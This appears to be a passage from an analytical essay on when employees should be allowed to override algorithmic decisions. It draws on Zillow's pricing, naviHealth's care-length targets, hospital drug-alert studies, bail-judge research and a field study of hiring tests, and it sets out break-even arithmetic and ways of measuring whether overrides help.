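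Zillow's purchases rose from more than 3,800 houses in the second quarter to 9,680 in the third. An employee in southern California, quoted by the property news site Inman (2021), said that Zillow was buying 74 percent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives had wanted 50 to 60 percent. In Phoenix, the median price Zillow paid rose from $351,000 in May to $475,000 in September, $65,000 above the median for the area. Michigan Public (2021) put the programme's third-quarter loss at about $304 million. In November, Zillow closed the business, cut about a quarter of its staff and expected to write down the value of its houses by as much as $569 million in total.

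On this evidence, Zillow overrode its pricing algorithm, though people often cite it as a company that trusted an algorithm too much. Its offers were well above both the model's and the analysts' estimates of the market price. The investors' lawyers write in *Brief in Opposition* (Berman, Matt and colleagues, 2026), a filing to the US Supreme Court, that managers "had overridden the pricing model". The analysts lost their influence to a rule that executives had added on top of the software. If Zillow had strictly enforced the algorithm's price, its offers that summer would have been lower.

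It is uncertain how much of the loss came from the add-ons. If the algorithm values a house at $400,000 and Zillow adds 7 percent, it pays $428,000 and loses 6.5 percent if the house resells at $400,000. Zillow expected to lose 5 to 7 percent on the houses it still had to sell, so the add-ons could in principle account for nearly all of the loss. But price growth slowed at the same time, a shortage of contractors delayed repairs, and not every house carried the maximum add-on. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the company's failure to predict prices several months ahead. The executives also had some reason to raise offers in the spring, when the algorithm's estimates had been too low, although they were slow to stop when the market turned.

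The analysts appear to have been right that summer that Zillow was paying too much, which supports keeping a person who can refuse a purchase. But nobody has published what the analysts' own prices would have earned, and we can't tell from this case whether they would have beaten the unaltered algorithm over several years.

Other companies in the business kept people in the process. Court Cunningham, who heads the property start-up Orchard, told The Real Deal (2021) that its automated valuation covered about 70 percent of the process and that people stepped in for the rest, or when there were too few comparable sales. Cunningham thought it was key for the system to identify its low-confidence valuations. That arrangement suits the broken-leg argument, except that software can report low confidence only about the things it measures, so it would still report high confidence in its prediction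 about the man with the broken leg.

The investors' lawsuit is set for trial in September 2027, so none of these facts has been tested at trial yet. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed the investors to sue as a group. An appeal court upheld that decision in September 2025, and Zillow then asked the Supreme Court to review it. The dispute is about whether Zillow misled investors when it credited better pricing models for the jump in purchases. Zillow does not seem to deny that the add-ons existed. According to the appeal ruling, reprinted in *Zillow Group v. Jaeger* (2026), Zillow argued that it first disclosed the "manual overlays" in November 2021, after the period covered by the suit.

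### Overrides as an early warning

Zillow also shows what a company can learn from overrides before the results come in. Barton said the business needed to forecast prices three to six months ahead. An analyst who thought an offer was too high could say so the same day, but the sale that would prove her right might be half a year away, and in that time Zillow could buy thousands more houses at the wrong price. If dozens of analysts in different cities all start cutting the algorithm's prices, the company has a warning long before it could get one from its sales figures.

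The warning is less useful where results come quickly. A supermarket learns within days whether an order was too small, even if nobody could have changed the order. A company with fast and reliable results can therefore argue that it hardly needs its employees' opinions to find faults in the system.

A company can also collect employees' opinions without acting on them, by asking employees to record what they would have done. This would show how the software's decision turned out when an employee disagreed with it. But employees may not put much work into a form that changes nothing, for the reason Aghion and Tirole give. In their model, an employee who makes the decision himself always gains when the company knows more, so he has every reason to share information. An employee whom the company can overrule may prefer to keep quiet, because a better-informed company will overrule him more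 often. He shares what he knows only if β is greater than e, which means that the two sides' interests must be fairly close. Where they are very close and sharing takes some effort, company control can even encourage him to speak up.

A warning also has to reach somebody who will act on it. Zillow's analysts objected, as did Amazon's warehouse managers on Slack. But Zillow's analysts could no longer change the price, so executives could ignore them without immediate consequences. If the analysts had been able to block purchases, Project Ketchup would have stalled within days and the executives would have had to deal with the disagreement. They might still have overruled the analysts, but they would have had to do it openly.

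### Responsibility without control

Another argument for keeping the override is that people should not answer for results they cannot change. Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that companies expect the people who review automated decisions to take responsibility for them, but give these reviewers no power over the system. Content moderators at social networks, for example, review posts that software selects and tick boxes that correspond to the company's removal policies, under pressure to work fast.

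This matters to the company as well as to its staff. Suppose a supermarket judges a department head by how much food she throws away. If the software sets every order and she can't change it, her waste figures mostly measure the software. A bonus based on them will reward or punish her largely for luck and give her no useful incentive.

One reply is that a company can remove the responsibility along with the override. It can judge the department head on how well she displays the food and rotates the stock, and hold the people who run the ordering system responsible for the orders. Clyde would accept much of this. He wants executives and engineers to be accountable, and he doubts that more human reviewers would help, since they could never keep up with the volume of automated decisions. He also questions whether the outcome of a case should depend on which reviewer gets it. His argument is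 therefore mainly against having a reviewer who is responsible in name only, and a company can avoid that by giving the reviewer real power or by having no reviewer.

A company can restrict human override without removing it, as the care-management company naviHealth reportedly did. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, acquired naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's tool nH Predict compares a patient who has left hospital with earlier patients to estimate how many days of care the patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the tool's prediction, down from 3 percent earlier. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal, according to their report.

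On a stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had practically no discretion. If it applied to an average, an employee who let one patient stay four days longer than predicted had to make up those days elsewhere, perhaps by ending another patient's care early. In either case, the employee could formally depart from the prediction but would face consequences for doing so. A patient who falls and breaks a leg during rehabilitation may need weeks more care than anyone predicted on the day of admission.

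UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. That could be true of the formal process even if the reported target was real, because a target influences the people who apply the criteria.

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed denials, and that more than 90 percent of the appealed denials were reversed. If both figures are right, the appeals show serious errors but not the overall error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law takes precedence over the state laws behind them. He let the families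 continue with claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

The naviHealth case mainly shows that a company can remove discretion through performance targets while leaving the formal rules unchanged. It does not show that naviHealth's staff would have predicted patients' needs better than the tool did. UnitedHealth also had a financial interest in shorter stays, so some of the alleged harm may come from what it wanted the tool to achieve, and staff with full discretion would have felt the same pressure to shorten stays.

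### Lost skill and workarounds

Employees who never make a decision themselves may forget how to make it. If the software then fails, or conditions change so much that its predictions are useless, the company will need judgement that its employees may have lost. This argument is plausible, but direct evidence for it, such as measurements of employees' skill before and after a company removed their override, is hard to find.

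The closest evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced image-recognition software to help doctors find polyps in the bowel. Before the centres introduced the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the software. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

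If the software did cause the decline, the finding suggests that skill can fade within months, a loss that a company should consider before it hands decisions to software. But keeping the override did not keep the doctors in practice, even though they could ignore the software whenever they liked. An employee who may change any order but accepts nearly all of them, perhaps out of automation bias, may lose her skill about as fast as one who has no choice. A company that wants to preserve skill would do better to have its staff make some decisions unaided, which it could do even under hard enforcement by switching the software off on certain days.

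The company can also reply that not every skill is worth preserving. If the software is reliable and a few experts can take over when it breaks down, hundreds of store employees don't need to know how to forecast yoghurt demand. This argument is convincing for a local fault, but less so for an event such as the pandemic, which upset Zillow's predictions everywhere at once. A few experts could not make all the decisions in that situation.

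Removing discretion is also likely to lead to workarounds. An employee who cannot change a decision can often change the information it is based on. Suppose the ordering system proposes twelve packs and the employee wants eight but cannot change the order. If she records four packs in the stockroom that don't exist, the system will propose eight. She has made the same override, but the company has no record of it. The false stock figure also stays in the system, which will keep ordering too little until someone counts the stock.

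Most of the evidence here is also anecdotal. Some Amazon warehouses altered their time records while managers could still override the staffing system, so we can't tell from them whether hard enforcement would make such behaviour more common. The company's reply is again to make records automatic, which works well for facts a machine can check, such as who signed in at a station. This helps less when the software depends on an employee's report, such as that a delivery of fruit arrived damaged or that a patient cannot yet climb the stairs at home.

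## How to tell whether overrides are too frequent

Whether an override is worth making depends on how likely it is to be right and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the override is right, L the loss when a system error goes uncorrected, and C the loss from a wrongful override. The override saves L with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so it pays on average when

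p × L > (1 − p) × C.

An override breaks even when p, the chance that it is right, equals C / (C + L), where C is the cost of a wrongful override and L is the cost of an uncorrected error. If the two costs are equal, the break-even chance is one half, and an employee should override only when she is more likely to be right than wrong. If an uncorrected error costs five times as much as a wrongful override, the break-even chance is one in six, and she should sometimes override even though she is probably wrong.

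Two changes to the same order can require very different success rates to break even. In the supermarket data, losing a sale cost about 4.14 times as much as holding a surplus unit. An employee who removes one unit risks a lost sale to avoid a surplus, so she has to be right about 81 percent of the time. An employee who adds one has to be right only about 19 percent of the time.

Overrides are too frequent when the marginal override falls below the break-even chance.

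### Too many overrides, but worth having

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Staff override 200 decisions, correcting 60 errors and introducing 140 new ones. The number of errors rises from 100 to 180, so a company that only counted errors would remove the override. But if each uncorrected system error causes a loss of 5 (L) and each wrongful override a loss of 1 (C), overrides reduce the total loss. Without them, the 100 system errors cause a loss of 500. With them, the 40 remaining system errors cause a loss of 200 and the 140 wrongful overrides a loss of 140, for a total of 340.

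Now suppose that the staff felt confident about half of their overrides and hesitated over the other half.

| Overrides | Right | Wrong | Loss avoided | Loss added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 confident | 50 | 50 | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| 100 hesitant | 10 | 90 | 50 | 90 | −40 |
| All 200 | 60 | 140 | 300 | 140 | 160 |

The hesitant overrides are right 10 percent of the time, which is below one in six, so the staff override too often. The company would gain 40 if the staff gave up the hesitant overrides, but it would lose 160 if it removed all overrides.

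This result depends on how much an uncorrected error costs compared with a wrongful override. If it cost more than nine times as much, the hesitant overrides would be worth keeping. If it cost less than about 2.3 times as much, removing every override would be better than keeping them all. Between those ratios, the company has too many overrides but would still do worse by removing them all.

### The missing counterfactual

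The example assumes somebody knows which 60 overrides were right. A real company usually doesn't know, because it never observes the outcome of the decision it didn't make.

A company can sometimes infer what would have happened without an override from what happened with it. If an employee cuts an order from twelve packs to eight and two are left over, then twelve packs would have left six, and the cut was right. If all eight sell, the company knows only that customers wanted at least eight, so it can't tell whether the cut was right.

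A bank can see whether a customer repays after a low-side override, which approves someone the model would reject, but a high-side override turns the applicant down, so there is no loan to track. The bank's records will therefore show the bad loans that underwriters let through but not the good customers they turned away. Employers have the same problem with rejected applicants. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, calls this the selective label problem. It arises there because only defendants whom a judge releases have the chance to reoffend or miss a hearing.

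One simple way to estimate how rejected people would have behaved is to assume that they would have behaved like accepted people with the same score. This ignores anything the decision-maker knew that the score left out. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have the same score, and underwriters refuse 200 of them after learning that their employer is about to close. If 5 percent of the other 800 default, this method predicts ten defaults among the 200, which makes the refusals look pointless even though the true number might have been 60.

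Employees can't see the missing outcome either. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't experiment. A manager who always adds two workers to the recommended number never finds out whether that number would have been enough.

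### Randomly assigning discretion

A company can get around the missing counterfactual by randomly choosing which employees may override, then comparing the total results of the two groups. It doesn't need to know which overrides were right, because with enough employees the groups would otherwise have done about equally well. Zhao and colleagues assigned the vending workers this way. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment, the car-parts retailer followed its tool in about 15 percent of stores for each product and its merchants' decisions in the rest.

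What a trial can show about overrides depends on what it randomises. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, and their error rates were no different from those in the control group. The judges were free to ignore the score, so the trial measured its value as advice. It can't show what would have happened if the court had enforced the score.

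A trial that compares full discretion with none measures only the combined effect of all overrides. In the worked example, it would show that discretion is worth 160, and the company might leave its policy unchanged without noticing the 40 it could still gain. To learn about the marginal override, the company needs a third group with partial discretion, like the vending workers who had a cap.

Random assignment also assumes that what happens in one group doesn't affect the other. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* randomised patients to test warnings about drugs that may harm people with acute kidney injury. A doctor who saw warnings for some patients could have learned from them and treated the others better too, which would have hidden part of the benefit. The researchers found little sign of this, since the effect did not change as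 the study went on. As alternatives, they mention cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole groups, such as hospital wards, and stepped-wedge trials, which move every group to the new system at different times.

In a warehouse the groups would affect each other much more, because a worker who leaves one area must go to another. A staffing trial would probably have to assign whole sites for whole shifts, which leaves fewer independent observations. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions in a group and ρ measures how similar results within a group are. With 100 decisions per shift and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is about 6, so 10,000 decisions provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

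### Comparing heavy and light overriders

If a company can't run a trial, it can compare employees who override often with those who rarely do. Research on managers who overrule hiring tests uses a version of this design. The comparison is reliable only if both groups face similar cases and are otherwise about equally good at their jobs.

*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* illustrates how easily the first assumption can fail. It covers 102,887 drug warnings in the emergency department of a teaching hospital, where doctors overrode 57 percent of the warnings for the most severely ill patients and 69 percent for the least severely ill. A doctor who mostly saw mild cases would therefore tend to have a high override rate and healthier patients, and overriding would look beneficial even if it had no effect. The bias could go the other way in a supermarket.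 Stores with erratic demand are hard to forecast, so their managers may override more and still get worse results, which a careless analyst would blame on the overrides.

Residents in the same department overrode 64 percent of warnings and senior faculty 56 percent, so comparing heavy and light overriders would also partly compare junior doctors with senior ones. An analyst can adjust for seniority and severity, which the hospital records, but not for unrecorded factors such as the private information that may have led to the override.

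### Randomly assigning cases

Some courts assign cases to judges at random. Each judge then gets a similar mix of defendants, so large differences in results must come from the judges.

Suppose two judges each get 1,000 defendants. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 85 miss their hearing. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 do. The lenient judge's 200 additional releases account for 50 missed hearings, a rate of 25 percent, compared with 12 percent among the strict judge's 700. The lenient judge's results thus supply some of the outcomes missing from the strict judge's. Those outcomes are for defendants on whom the two judges' standards differ, so the design is well suited to studying marginal decisions.

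The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, which is doubtful if they disagree about who is dangerous. The calculation also leaves out defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose 2018 study of bail decisions is Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's main example, dealt with this group by running simulations under several assumptions about how these defendants would have behaved.

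Another difficulty is that judges may have aims the analyst doesn't measure, which researchers call the omitted payoff problem. When sentencing, a judge may want to punish or deter, so a decision that looks like a poor prediction may serve another purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by studying bail decisions in a place where the law lets judges consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

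Angelova and colleagues (2025) applied the design to overrides and found that some of the 62 judges they studied did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct. A company could run the same kind of study wherever employees draw cases from a common queue, such as loan applications or insurance claims. The method wouldn't work for store managers, because they always order for their own store.

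### Replaying old cases

A company with good records can run old cases through an algorithm and compare its choices with what people decided at the time, as Amazon did with its demand forecasts. This costs little and puts nobody at risk, but the company has to know how the algorithm's choices would have turned out. A bank can test a stricter lending rule this way because it knows what happened to every loan the rule would have refused, but to test a looser rule it would have to guess how the additional borrowers would have behaved.

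Replays also test only one algorithm at a time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues built could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) examined a simpler scoring tool already in use and found that its recommendations contained more errors than the judges' own decisions. Engineers can also make an algorithm look better in a replay than it is by tuning it on the cases they use to test it, or by giving it records that were corrected after the original decisions.

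Even a fair replay usually compares the algorithm alone with people alone, but a company deciding about overrides has to compare the algorithm alone with the algorithm plus an employee who can overrule it.

### Expert review and hospital drug alerts

Hospitals have studied overrides for longer than most companies have, mainly by asking experts to judge them afterwards. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against rules about allergies, doses, kidney function and other drugs the patient takes, and warns the doctor of possible problems. In most systems, the doctor can override the warning.

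*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such warnings. Doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of them. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and doctors working from patients' charts, considered between 29.4 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate. The share they considered appropriate varied greatly by type of warning, from at least 63 percent for drug allergies in every study that judged them to anywhere between 0 and 95 percent for interactions between drugs.

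Overrides can be very frequent and still be mostly justified. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 warnings from a rule-based system in a Seoul emergency department. Only 28 were relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 of the warnings, and the reviewers thought that 340 of these overrides were justified. But the other 15 overrides were of relevant warnings, so doctors overrode more than half of the 28 relevant ones.

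Forcing doctors to obey the warnings would have prevented 15 wrongful overrides and imposed 340 needless changes to sound prescriptions. By the break-even formula, this would have been worthwhile only if ignoring a relevant warning (C) was, on average, about 23 times as harmful as a needless change (L). That is quite possible for a fatal drug interaction but unlikely for a slightly high dose of a stomach medicine. Park and colleagues chose these 20 warnings because doctors often overrode them, so the balance for the whole system may be different.

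Expert review depends on reviewers being able to recognise a good decision from the file. A good override may look careless if the doctor learned something at the bedside and didn't write it down, and reviewers may approve a bad one because they share the doctor's mistaken belief. Agreement between reviewers doesn't solve this problem, and it is not always high. Researchers measure it with kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Poly and colleagues report values from 0.79 to 0.97, but Park and colleagues got only 0.47 for whether a warning was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor responded well.

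The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on which cases are reviewed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined eight overrides of drug-interaction warnings from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Reviewers still considered 68.2 percent of them appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) also drew most of its sample from heavy overriders, but it covered warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and its reviewers considered only 29.4 percent of the overrides appropriate. Those reviewers knew they might be judging frequent overriders, which may have made them harsher.

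Finally, the computer log may record an override as an acceptance. In Seoul, many doctors cancelled a prescription after a warning and then entered the same one again. Park and colleagues counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours. By that definition, doctors had overridden at least 155 of the 182 warnings that the log showed as accepted. A company that counts overrides only from its software's log could also undercount them, especially where employees have learned to avoid an official override.

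Some evidence suggests that expert judgements reflect real harm. In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues cite, patients suffered 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The patients in the two groups may have differed in other ways, so obeying the warnings might not have prevented the extra events. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm.

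Some studies measure only whether people obey warnings. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that mandatory warnings stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings 54.2 percent and reminders about 1 percent. Enforcement clearly changes what doctors do, but whether patients benefit depends on how many of the flagged prescriptions were wrong.

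### Does measurement require enforcement?

Amazon's planners said they could not truly measure their staffing algorithm's accuracy unless managers had to follow it. According to IT之家, the company's documents described managers' resistance as proof that advice alone doesn't change behaviour, rather than as a sign that automation has limits. A high override rate fits either interpretation, so Amazon would need better evidence to choose between them.

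The planners are right that the recommendations managers accept are a biased sample. In the worked example, the system is right in 90 percent of its 1,000 decisions. The staff override 200, including 60 of the 100 errors, so only 40 of the 800 decisions they accept are wrong. Anyone who judged the system by those 800 would think it was 95 percent accurate.

But the company can correct this bias by enforcing the system's decisions in a random share of cases. If it enforced one in ten, then after 10,000 decisions it would have a random sample of 1,000, enough to estimate the system's accuracy to within about two percentage points. It would lose a tenth of the value of its overrides during the test. In the example, overrides are worth 160 per 1,000 decisions, so the company would lose 160 in total, compared with 1,600 if it enforced all 10,000 decisions.

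An even more informative test would apply only when an employee tries to override. The company would block one in ten of her attempts at random and let the system's decision stand, which would reveal the outcome that the override would have hidden. Over 10,000 decisions, the company would block about 200 of her 2,000 attempted overrides and find that she had been right in about 60 of them. The margin of error would be roughly six percentage points, small enough to show that her overrides are right more often than the one in six needed to break even. If employees also recorded how sure they were, the company could check the confident and hesitant overrides separately.

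In a warehouse, Amazon would have to enforce the software's decisions for whole shifts at whole sites, for the reasons given above, and it would need many such shifts. It would also have to decide what to do when a manager asks for enforcement to stop, as one did during its first test. Managers would still need a way to stop the software in an emergency, but analysts should count every shift in its randomly assigned group, even if enforcement ended early. Dropping the interrupted shifts would remove many of the cases in which the software did worst.

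A company that permanently enforced every automated decision would learn that the system is 90 percent accurate, but not that its staff could have caught 60 of the 100 errors. Shopifreaks quotes a planning document that calls enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism", which is a claim about changing managers' behaviour, not measuring accuracy.

### Choosing the outcome

Every design depends on what the company counts as a good result. Profit is an obvious choice for stock and prices, but a manager can raise profit in her own area at the expense of another, so the company has to measure it across both areas. Hiring researchers often use tenure, or how long a new employee stays, because employers record it reliably. If a manager overrules a test to hire someone brilliant who leaves after a year, the override will look like a mistake by that measure, even if the company was glad to have the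 employee.

People's impressions are a poor substitute for measured outcomes. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had saved them time, but they took 19 percent longer with the tools than without them. Managers and the engineers who built the software may be just as wrong about whether overrides help.

The company may also leave out harm to others, which can change whether employees are judged to override too often. Suppose that when the system wrongly leaves an area short of staff, the remaining workers hurry and some get hurt. If the company counts only its own losses, L is 5 and the hesitant overrides in the example produce a net loss of 40. If the harm to workers raises L to 10, the same overrides produce a net gain of 10, because their 10 percent success rate is just above the break-even chance of one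 in eleven.

A trial of staffing software that measured only packages and labour hours would miss any effect on injuries, which are a real concern in this setting. Internal Amazon records reported by the news organisation Reveal in 2020 showed significantly higher injury rates at the company's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones in each of the previous four years (the AI Incident Database reproduces the article). These figures don't isolate the effect of staffing software.

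### Short trials and rare disasters

Most trials are too short to capture everything that matters. If employees who lose discretion also lose initiative or skill, for example, a trial of a few weeks is unlikely to show it. A short trial can also understate how well the software can work, because employees need time to get used to it and engineers need time to fix it. A trial in a quiet month reveals little about what would happen during a holiday rush.

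Rare disasters are even harder to measure. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the statistical rule of three puts its highest plausible rate at about 3/n. Suppose a company enforces 2,000 decisions, saves 0.05 per decision and sees no disaster. The true disaster rate could still be as high as 0.15 percent. If a disaster costs 1,000, the expected loss could be as much as 1.5 per decision, thirty times the saving. The company would need other evidence, such as records of near misses or of disasters elsewhere.

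A large number of decisions may also amount to only one real test if the same event affects them all. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in a single quarter, but all of them were exposed to the same slowdown in prices. A trial of its pricing that ended before the slowdown would have given results that looked precise but missed the main danger.

A hospital trial that began in 2006 shows why someone has to watch individual cases as well as averages. The University of Pennsylvania's health system tested a nearly hard stop, an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe two drugs together: warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Doctors refrained from reordering the drug after about 57 percent of these alerts, compared with 13.5 percent in the control group. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited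 too long for a drug they needed, though none of them came to harm. Counting how often doctors obeyed the alert made it look successful and would not have revealed these delays.

### Who owns the data

A company that wants to remove overrides usually owns the records needed to judge whether it should. It decides whether to run a trial, which outcome to measure, and whether to share the result outside the company. Researchers generally need a company's permission to study its employees, so the published studies come from companies that agreed to be studied and may not represent the rest. A company that sells decision software also has more reason to publish a trial in which overrides did harm than one in which they helped.

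Amazon's research on injuries shows how much these choices can matter. According to the US Senate committee responsible for health and labour (HELP), Project Soteria was the company's first causal analysis of warehouse injuries. Its researchers initially recommended changes to Amazon's policies on time off and on disciplining workers for their speed. The committee reports that Amazon's leaders rejected the recommendations and had the same researchers use the same data to look for ways to maximise productivity without increasing injuries, rather than ways to reduce injuries. The committee acknowledges limits in the documents it could analyse.

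Reveal's article raised a similar problem with published figures. Amazon had publicly denied that injuries rose during its busiest sales weeks, but its confidential records showed that they did. Amazon strongly denied misleading anyone and said that Reveal had misinterpreted the safety measure (Carrier Management, 2020). Outsiders could examine the dispute only because somebody had leaked the records. For the staffing software, outsiders have only projected savings and no published comparison of shifts with and without overrides. Amazon describes the projections as theoretical estimates because it is still testing the system (IT之家).

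## Evidence from hiring

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) is the main field study of overrides in hiring. It used records from a company that sells job tests to study 15 of that company's clients, all filling the same kind of low-skilled service job. The economists could not reveal the job, but it resembled data entry, test grading or call-centre work, in which each person does one task alone. Turnover was a constant problem for the employers. The median worker left after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training.

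Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in situations at work. An algorithm weighted the answers by how well they had predicted earlier workers' performance, especially how long people stayed, and gave each applicant a colour. About 48 percent scored green (high potential), 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. The firms adopted the test at various dates up to about 2013, so it is a much simpler tool than today's AI models.

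The hiring managers were recruiters who usually did not supervise the people they chose. They had each applicant's colour rating from the test as well as the résumé and interview. Their firms encouraged them to use the rating but let them hire whom they preferred. The records from after testing began cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

### Bias and good information look alike

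A manager who hires a yellow applicant over a green one may have private information, or may just have enjoyed the interview. Hoffman and colleagues built a model to tell these apart. In it, a manager values each applicant at

(1 − k)a + kb.

Here a is the applicant's quality as a worker, and b is something that appeals to the manager but doesn't matter to the firm, such as a shared hobby. The manager's bias, k, ranges from 0 to 1 and also covers honest mistakes, such as overconfidence in reading people. The manager sees b directly but gets only a noisy private signal of a. The less noise in that signal, the better her information.

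Greens are better workers on average, so a manager with no bias and no private information would hire only greens. Good information changes that because it spreads out her estimates, and some yellows then look better than most greens. Bias has the same effect for a different reason. It takes weight away from quality, where greens have an advantage, and puts it on b, where they have none. In the model, the number of yellows she hires depends on the ratio

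(1 − k)(μG − μY) / √((1 − k)²σ² + k²σb²).

The numerator is the average quality gap between greens and yellows, weighted by how much she cares about it. The denominator is the spread of her valuations within a colour. It depends on σ, which measures how much her estimates of quality vary and is larger when she has more information, and on σb, which measures how much b varies. She hires more yellows when the ratio is smaller.

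In an invented example that shows the problem, greens stay 122 days on average and yellows 110, half the applicants are green and half are yellow, and managers hire one applicant in five. An informed manager has a σ of 24 days and an uninformed one a σ of zero. A biased manager has a k of 0.5, and σb is also 24.

| Manager | Ratio | Yellows among hires | Average stay of hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, unbiased | 0.50 | 33% | 151 days |
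| Uninformed, biased | 0.50 | 33% | 118 days |
| Informed, biased | 0.35 | 38% | 141 days |

The first two managers overrule the test equally often, so counting their overrides would not distinguish them. But one beats the 122 days that the firm would get by picking greens at random, and the other falls short.

The link between overrides and results is more informative. Suppose one manager overrules the test more often than another and her hires turn out worse. If she were unbiased, she would overrule it more often only because she had better information, and her hires would then be better. So she must be biased or mistaken to some degree.

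The third manager shows the limit of this reasoning. She overrules the test more often than the first manager and hires worse people, and this pattern correctly indicates that she is biased. But her hires stay 19 days longer than greens picked at random, because she also knows a lot. Hoffman and colleagues prove that, for any given quality of information, a firm does better with full discretion than with none if the manager's bias is low enough.

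### Counting exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues call it an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one does. They count every pair in which the manager hired the lower-scoring applicant and not the higher-scoring one, then divide by the largest number of such pairs possible with the same applicants and number of jobs. They divide because a simple count would be unfair to managers who had few green applicants to choose from.

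Suppose a manager has two jobs to fill from a pool of three greens, two yellows and one red. If she hires a green and a yellow, she makes two exceptions, because she has put the yellow ahead of two unhired greens. She would have made the most exceptions by hiring the red and a yellow. The red would have gone ahead of three greens and the other yellow, and the hired yellow ahead of the same three greens, for a total of seven. Her exception rate is therefore 2/7, or 29 percent. If she had hired a green and the red, it would have been 4/7, or 57 percent.

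Across the nearly 3,700 real pools, managers made an average of 22 percent of the possible exceptions. This does not mean they overruled 22 percent of the test's recommendations. Random hiring from the small pool would give an average exception rate of 42 percent. In the study, 86 percent of workers came from pools with fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced, so managers were not ignoring the test. Some managers consistently made more exceptions than others, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

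### How long the hires stayed

The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare changes in tenure with and without it. Testing lengthened tenure by 0.23 log points, or just over 25 percent. It also made new workers 7.5 percentage points more likely to stay a full year. The research organisation NBER circulated an earlier draft that put the gain in tenure at about 15 percent, and its summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, still gives that figure. Managers could overrule the test throughout, so both estimates measure its effect as advice to managers.

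They then studied overrides by comparing managers at the same location, adjusting for the size and colours of their applicant pools and for local unemployment. They also asked whether locations with more exceptions had gained less from the test. The table gives their estimates with the fullest set of adjustments.

| Outcome | Change with one standard deviation more exceptions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
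| Tenure, between managers (log points) | −0.056 | 0.028 |
| Gain in tenure from testing, between locations (log points) | −0.142 | 0.057 |
| Output per hour, between managers | −0.111 | 0.095 |
| Gain in output per hour from testing, between locations | −0.137 | 0.217 |

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with tenure 5 to 6 percent shorter for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate. The standard error is half the size of the estimate, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10 percent. The difference between locations was larger. Testing lengthened tenure by about 26 percent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 10 percent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

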